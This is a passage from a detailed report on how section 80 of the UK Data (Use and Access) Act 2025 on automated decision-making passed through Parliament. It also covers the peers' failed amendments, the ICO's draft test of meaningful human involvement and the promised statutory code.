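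His words may matter in court. Since the 1993 case *Pepper v Hart*, judges have been able to use ministers' statements in Parliament as evidence of what a law was intended to do, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* explains. They do this mainly where the wording is ambiguous, as the undefined term "meaningful" might be.

Vallance kept the minister's powers under Article 22D and said regulations could set a deadline if controllers were slow to provide human intervention, a use peers might welcome because Article 22C has no deadline. Like Jones, he rejected "predominantly", adding that uncertainty about when the safeguards applied might deter organisations from using systems that benefit people.

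Camrose had tried in December to delete the power to define what counts as meaningful. He was now comfortable with the Bill's arrangements, but he recognised how much depended on that phrase and said he was "certainly more supportive" of Amendment 36, which called for a definition. Kidron and Colville had both signed the amendment, although Colville still feared that ministers would weaken the definition. Of all the amendments to Clause 80, it probably had the best chance of winning a vote, but Camrose had not promised his party's support.

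### Amendment 33 and the promised code

Clement-Jones said he wanted to delete the clause because, under the Bill, "protection against solely automated decision-making applies only to decisions made using sensitive data". This fairly describes the restriction in Article 22B, apart from the bar on recognised legitimate interests, but it is wrong about the safeguards in Article 22C.

If an insurer's system refused someone a policy because of their postcode, Article 22B would not stop the insurer from automating that decision, but Article 22C would still require the four safeguards, including a way to contest the refusal. In its evidence to MPs, Public Law Project also treated the loss of the old right and the safeguards for permitted decisions as separate problems. The four safeguards are the same for all data, although Clement-Jones went on to say that decisions based on data such as postcode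 or nationality would have "weaker safeguards". The Bill weakened the rule on whether an organisation may automate the decision at all.

Clement-Jones's Amendment 33 would have deleted the clause, but its explanatory note called it a probing amendment, meant to draw assurances from the minister about a forthcoming ICO code of practice. The regulator must prepare such a code under statute, and it carries more legal weight than the regulator's ordinary guidance. Clement-Jones said he had received "considerable assurance" since Grand Committee that the code would be quite detailed. In the main debate he had asked whether it would define meaningful human involvement, and what redress and transparency it would require. He assumed it would cover both the public and private sectors. Vallance replied that he would come to the code in the next group of amendments, so peers voted on Amendment 26 before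 they heard his offer.

Peers debated Amendment 33 together with Kidron's Amendment 41, which proposed a code on children and AI. Much of her evidence concerned consumer products, such as a voice assistant that had told a ten-year-old to touch a live plug with a coin. Baroness Harding argued that codes work, because the existing design code for children's services had led technology companies to make real changes.

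Vallance answered both amendments by committing the government to make regulations under the Data Protection Act requiring the ICO to produce a code on AI and solely automated decision-making. The code would give controllers practical guidance and cover the protection of individuals, including children. He said the work would be "an early priority" once the Bill became law and promised to involve peers.

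Vallance gave no date, and the Bill would not mention his promise of a code. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations, but these would only require a code to be written, and the ICO would have its own views on what went into it. Vallance declined to settle the contents in advance, which left most of Clement-Jones's questions unanswered.

The title was also narrower than many peers wanted. Someone like Cara, whose underwriter reads the file but usually follows the score, would not clearly benefit from guidance on "solely" automated decisions, though the part on AI might help her. Although a code can explain what the law requires of a controller, it cannot restore the old restriction or extend the four safeguards to new cases.

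Earlier in the evening Clement-Jones had said a code would be acceptable if the Secretary of State did not have the sole right to define meaningful human involvement. Article 22D still let ministers make regulations on the subject, but he did not insist on removing that power. Kidron asked how the ICO would learn what Parliament wanted, and Vallance said the amendments and his own remarks would make that clear. Clement-Jones took this as a pledge that ministers and the ICO would discuss the code's contents with peers, including the meaning of human involvement. He called Clause 80 "probably the weakest link in the Bill" and withdrew his amendment.

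He then chose not to move Amendments 34 and 36, and Freeman's amendment fell with 34. He gave up a vote he might have won with Conservative help, in return for a code that might not contain the definition he wanted. But he lost little, because even Amendment 36 would have let ministers publish reasons for having no definition.

### The Commons and the final exchanges

UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025) shows that the second day of Report, on 28 January, started at Clause 90, so peers had no further chance to amend Clause 80 at that stage. Five days before Third Reading, nobody had tabled amendments for it, according to UK Parliament's *Lords 'tidies up' Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). Third Reading took place on 5 February, and the Bill moved to the Commons the next day.

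At the Commons Second Reading on 12 February, Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, accepted that Clause 80 made the safeguards more explicit but objected that ministers could "amend or set aside" them through regulations. She was wrong about amending, which Article 22D rules out, but ministers could still use the article to exempt some decisions from the safeguards. She also wanted a right to an explanation, which the clause does not clearly provide for individual decisions.

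Chris Bryant, the data protection minister, told her that Labour had added the requirement for meaningful human involvement and that the previous bill had lacked it. That was wrong, and Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* records that he apologised later in the debate. He said the phrase was still a vital addition to existing law. He then repeated the promise of a code and presented it as the way Labour had gone further than the Conservatives. Sir John Whittingdale, who had taken the earlier bill through part of its Commons stages, listed automated decision-making among the areas that Labour had left largely unchanged. The House gave the Bill its Second Reading without a vote.

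Campaigners tried again before the Commons committee met in March. The 5Rights Foundation wrote in *The Data (Use and Access Bill) and children's data* (2025) that the changes left children particularly vulnerable, and it asked for clarity and timelines. In a joint letter, delli Santi and other signatories appealed to the government's own priorities by arguing that weakening the safeguard would damage public confidence in AI and so slow its adoption. The regulator was more favourable. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's updated response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill* called the Bill a positive package that maintained high standards of data protection, though this assessment was of the whole Bill rather than Clause 80 specifically.

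Bryant's timetable allowed ten sittings, but the committee finished in four, on 4 and 11 March. MPs did not remove Clause 80 there or at their own Report stage on 7 May, whether or not they voted on it.

The Bill then went back and forth between the Houses from 12 May to 11 June, mostly because of a dispute over AI companies' use of copyright works. By 14 May the other points for MPs to settle concerned sex data, scientific research, the map of underground pipes and deepfake images. None concerned automated decisions, and at this stage the Houses consider only points they have not yet agreed on. The Lords do not appear to have voted on automated decisions again after 21 January.

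Ministers also had reason to hurry because the EU was reviewing whether UK law still protected personal data well enough for it to flow freely from the EU. In January, Clement-Jones had named the automated decision rules as one possible obstacle. Bryant told MPs on 10 June that a successful review depended on the UK having settled law as soon as possible. By then, peers who had held out over copyright had won reports with statutory deadlines. When the Bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, according to *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), the only commitment to a code on automated decisions was still the ministers' promise.

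## What the 2025 Act contains and what became of the promised code

Clause 80 became section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* without substantive change. The section contains the definitions, restrictions, safeguards and ministerial powers that the government had proposed, and none of the peers' amendments. It still does not define "meaningful", and a minister can still make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

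The minister has a wider power over decisions by the police and other law enforcement bodies. Regulations may amend section 50A of the Data Protection Act 2018, which defines solely automated and significant decisions for those bodies. Article 22D does not let the minister amend the general definitions. A minister could get much the same result by ruling on one class of cases after another, but an amendment could lower the test for every police decision at once.

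The ICO put several of the peers' demands into draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and others may appear in the code of practice.

| What peers wanted | Amendments | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction on solely automated significant decisions whatever the data | 113, 33 | Nowhere. The Act restricts them only for special category data or where the controller relies on recognised legitimate interests |
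| Safeguards for predominantly automated decisions | 114, 28 | Nowhere. The code may give advice on AI that assists people, but it cannot extend the safeguards |
| A test of meaningful human involvement | 110, 123, 36 | Draft guidance |
| No ministerial power to say what is meaningful | 115A, 29 | Nowhere. The power is in the Act |
| Trained reviewers who can change the result | 118, 123B, 32 | Draft guidance |
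| An explanation of the individual decision | 115, 123A | Draft guidance, as a reading of the Act's duty to give "information about decisions" |
| Limits on automated decisions about children | 27, 30 | No limit in the Act. The code must cover children's data |
| Compulsory public records of algorithms and their performance | 119 to 122, 34, 35 | Nowhere in section 80. The ATRS rests on government policy |
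| Five AI principles | 111, 26 | Nowhere as a separate duty |
| A report on automated decisions at work | 123C | Nowhere in section 80. Jones had pointed to employment law |

### Commencement and the EU's decision

The government brought section 80 fully into force on 5 February 2026. The section does not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Someone refused by a lender's software on 4 February therefore still has the rights in the old Article 22.

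On 19 December 2025 the European Commission renewed its decision on data flows to the UK, finding that UK law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The decision runs until 27 December 2031. The automated decision rules, which Clement-Jones had named as a possible obstacle, did not prevent renewal. However, the Commission assessed section 80 before any controller had used it, and it can suspend or repeal the decision if protection in the UK falls. Regulations under Article 22D that accepted token checks as meaningful could give it a reason to reconsider.

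### The ICO's draft test of human involvement

The ICO had promised to consult on new guidance by the end of 2025. It then postponed this to the winter, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026, according to the ICO's *ADM Guidance Consultation* (2026). In it, the ICO uses "ADM" (automated decision-making) to mean only significant decisions that are solely automated.

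The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft, sets out what a person should do for their involvement to be meaningful:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
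- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Checking only a sample leaves the other decisions with no human involvement. The person must also review each decision before the organisation applies it to anyone. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement.

The regulator's draft includes most of the test in Amendment 110, which ministers had kept out of the Act. It requires more of reviewers than Vallance did at Report, since he did not require them to understand how the system works.

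The test has less force there than it would have had in the Act. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. Organisations "must" ensure that human involvement is active and more than a token gesture, but the five criteria come under "should". A company with a poorly trained reviewer could therefore argue that it had fallen short of good practice without breaking the law, an argument that Amendment 110 would have ruled out.

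The ICO gives two examples that help to show what counts as meaningful human involvement. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful. In the second, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. This involvement is not meaningful because it comes after the system has made its decision.

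Neither example covers a reviewer who has full authority but spends only a few seconds on each file. The draft sets no minimum review time, but a reviewer who is supposed to consider the relevant data in every case would have trouble defending a five-second approval.

The chapter cites no regulations under Article 22D. It leaves organisations to apply the ICO's criteria to their own systems, much as Jones had said they would.

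### What a rejected job applicant can demand

Section 80 and the draft guidance make it possible to answer Lord Lucas's question about a job application. Suppose Dana applies for her first job. The employer's software scores her CV and an online test, then rejects her, and no employee sees the application. The ICO lists recruitment without meaningful human involvement among decisions with a similarly significant effect, so her rejection is a solely automated significant decision.

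Under the old Article 22, Dana could first have asked the employer to justify leaving the decision to software. The employer would have needed her explicit consent, a law permitting the decision, or a good argument that automation was necessary for entering into a contract with her. An employer with 20,000 applicants for 50 places might have been able to argue necessity, but one with 40 applicants probably could not. The rejection would have been unlawful if none of these exceptions applied. Even if one did, Dana could still have put her point of view, contested the result and had a person review it.

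Under section 80, if the employer used only ordinary data, it still needs a general legal basis for using that data, such as legitimate interests, but it no longer needs a special justification for leaving the decision to software. In return, Dana has the four safeguards in Article 22C, the first of which is information about the decision.

How much these safeguards help Dana depends on what "information about decisions" means. The article does not mention reasons, but the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) interprets the phrase broadly. On its reading, the employer must give Dana a concise explanation of why it reached this decision about her, and may not simply repeat its privacy notice. The employer should tell her which factors contributed, whether profiling was involved and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. If the final guidance keeps this reading, it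 will address Public Law Project's fear that general text in a privacy notice might be enough, though a court could still read the article more narrowly.

Dana should learn how to challenge the rejection when she receives it. Once she makes a request, the employer must act within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The reviewer should have suitable training, access to the original data and authority to change the outcome. But Article 22C does not require the employer to keep the vacancy open in the meantime, so Dana could win her review after someone else has started the job.

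The failed amendments would have changed her position in different ways:

- Amendment 113 would have restored a restriction on the decision itself. The employer would usually have needed Dana's explicit consent to leave it to software.
- Lucas's own Amendment 115 would have entitled her to know how the system had reached the result and how far any person had taken part.
- Under Holmes's Amendment 123A the employer would have had to say which of her data had probably counted, or what change would have produced a better outcome. It might have told her, for example, that a higher test score would have got her an interview.
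- Amendment 123B would have put the reviewer's training and authority into the statute.

Dana already has the safeguards because software alone rejected her, so extending them to predominantly automated decisions would have made no difference to her.

The ICO's draft would therefore give her most of what Lucas and Holmes wanted, but it does not oblige the employer to tell her what would have changed the result. Guidance could not give her what Amendment 113 offered, because section 80 permits the automation.

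Some automated rejections may fall outside Article 22C. The ICO does not treat a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a business accepting some payment cards and not others. If the employer's form automatically turns away everyone without a driving licence, Dana may have no Article 22C rights, even though a machine sent the rejection. This limit depends on how the system produces its result, whereas the peers' debates concentrated on how much a human takes part afterwards.

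#### If the software uses her health data

Suppose Dana's form mentions a year of serious illness and the software counts it against her. Health data is special category data, so Article 22B prohibits the automated rejection unless one of its conditions applies. The old Article 22 had a similar rule, so this part of Dana's protection has changed little.

The employer could ask for explicit consent, but it would have to cover all the personal data behind the decision, including her test results. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful when she might lose the job by refusing. If the employer relied on the contract condition instead, it would also need a substantial public interest condition. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) counts 23 of these, but few ordinary vacancies would fit any of them. In most cases the lawful course would be to have a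 person make the decision.

The prohibition applies even if health data played only a small part. It can also cover a guess about Dana's health, right or wrong, if the employer set out to make that guess or to treat her differently because of it. But if the software marks down every gap in employment without trying to infer the cause, Dana can be rejected for a gap caused by her illness without any deliberate use of health data. Article 22B then probably does not apply. The safeguards still apply, and an explanation that mentioned the gap would at least show her what to contest.

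#### If a recruiter approves every rejection unread

In the last version, a recruiter clicks "approve" on each rejection without opening the file. This meets hardly any of the ICO's criteria and is plainly a token gesture, so the decision counts as solely automated and Dana has the same rights as if no human had been involved. She might well have succeeded under the old Article 22 too, as the Uber drivers did in the Netherlands.

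She will find it hard to find out, because an employer that regards the recruiter as the decision-maker will send an ordinary rejection that doesn't mention Article 22C. The ICO has found evidence that this is common. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many had described their tools as only supporting human decisions, according to *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

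Thirty employers are too few to show how many UK applicants this affects. But the finding supports the peers who doubted that controllers could judge whether their own human involvement was "meaningful", since some of these employers had misjudged their own systems. Amendment 110 would have given them a fixed test. Amendment 28 would have helped Dana more directly, because an employer could not have escaped the safeguards by citing the recruiter's click.

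If Dana does discover what happened, she can complain to the regulator. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

### The regulations requiring a code

Vallance had promised that the code would be an early priority once the Bill became law. Ministers made the regulations requiring it on 16 April 2026, almost ten months after Royal Assent, and put them before Parliament on 21 April, according to UK Parliament's online record of the regulations (2026). The regulations came into force on 12 May.

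In the end, neither House had to approve the regulations, because ministers used the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House votes against them. The Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026), published on 22 May, gave them an information paragraph. The committee drew the House's special attention to regulations on automated passenger vehicles and student support, but not to these.

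The regulations require the regulator to prepare a code on the use of personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decision-making, with guidance on children's data. The power to require the code came from section 124A of the Data Protection Act, which another part of the 2025 Act had inserted. The regulations were not made under Article 22D and do not specify when human involvement in a decision counts as meaningful.

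Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, explained this approach in a letter to the Commons science committee. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), a website's summary with quotations, shows that he wanted to leave the code's contents largely to the ICO. Murray said the regulations do not define AI because there was no agreed definition. They define automated decision-making by reference to the decisions the safeguards already cover, so the term excludes predominantly automated decisions. The ICO could still use the heading of AI to discuss a system that advises a human decision-maker.

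Murray called such codes "authoritative, non-binding guidance" on existing duties, which is accurate but may understate their effect. Arnold & Porter expect that courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, and that the regulator will have to consider it when enforcing the law. An employer could depart from the code without automatically breaking the law, but would need to explain how else it had complied.

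*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the ICO intends its guidance to inform the code. If the code includes the guidance's five criteria for human involvement, they will gain legal weight without any change to section 80. The regulations do not require the ICO to include them, however, so Clement-Jones's question about whether the code would define meaningful involvement remains open.

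The code must also cover law enforcement, where Clement-Jones had feared secret decisions. The draft guidance covers only the general rules and refers police forces to separate guidance. The code does not cover the intelligence services, and an expert panel that reviews it may not consider national security.

### AI agents and the code's timetable

The regulator then extended its work to AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks such as booking or buying with limited supervision. It opened a call for evidence on them on 8 October 2026 and closed it on 20 November. By then the Information Commission had replaced the ICO, though it still uses the initials ICO. According to Rijo, the 37-page document covers six themes, including accountability, transparency and automated decision-making, and the replies will inform the statutory code.

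AI agents make human involvement harder to assess. A recruiter can read an application before rejecting it, but an agent may take many steps before anyone sees a result, and a person who approves only the last step may not know what the agent ruled out earlier. The regulator has good reason to collect evidence on this before writing the code, although organisations will then wait longer for settled advice.

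The guidance is late. In August 2026 Arnold & Porter reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's work on automated decision-making and the code as forthcoming. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect until 2027, and the expert panel must review it before it goes to Parliament. For now, controllers have the text of section 80, a draft interpretation of it, and older guidance that the ICO wrote for Article 22 and will withdraw once the new version is final.
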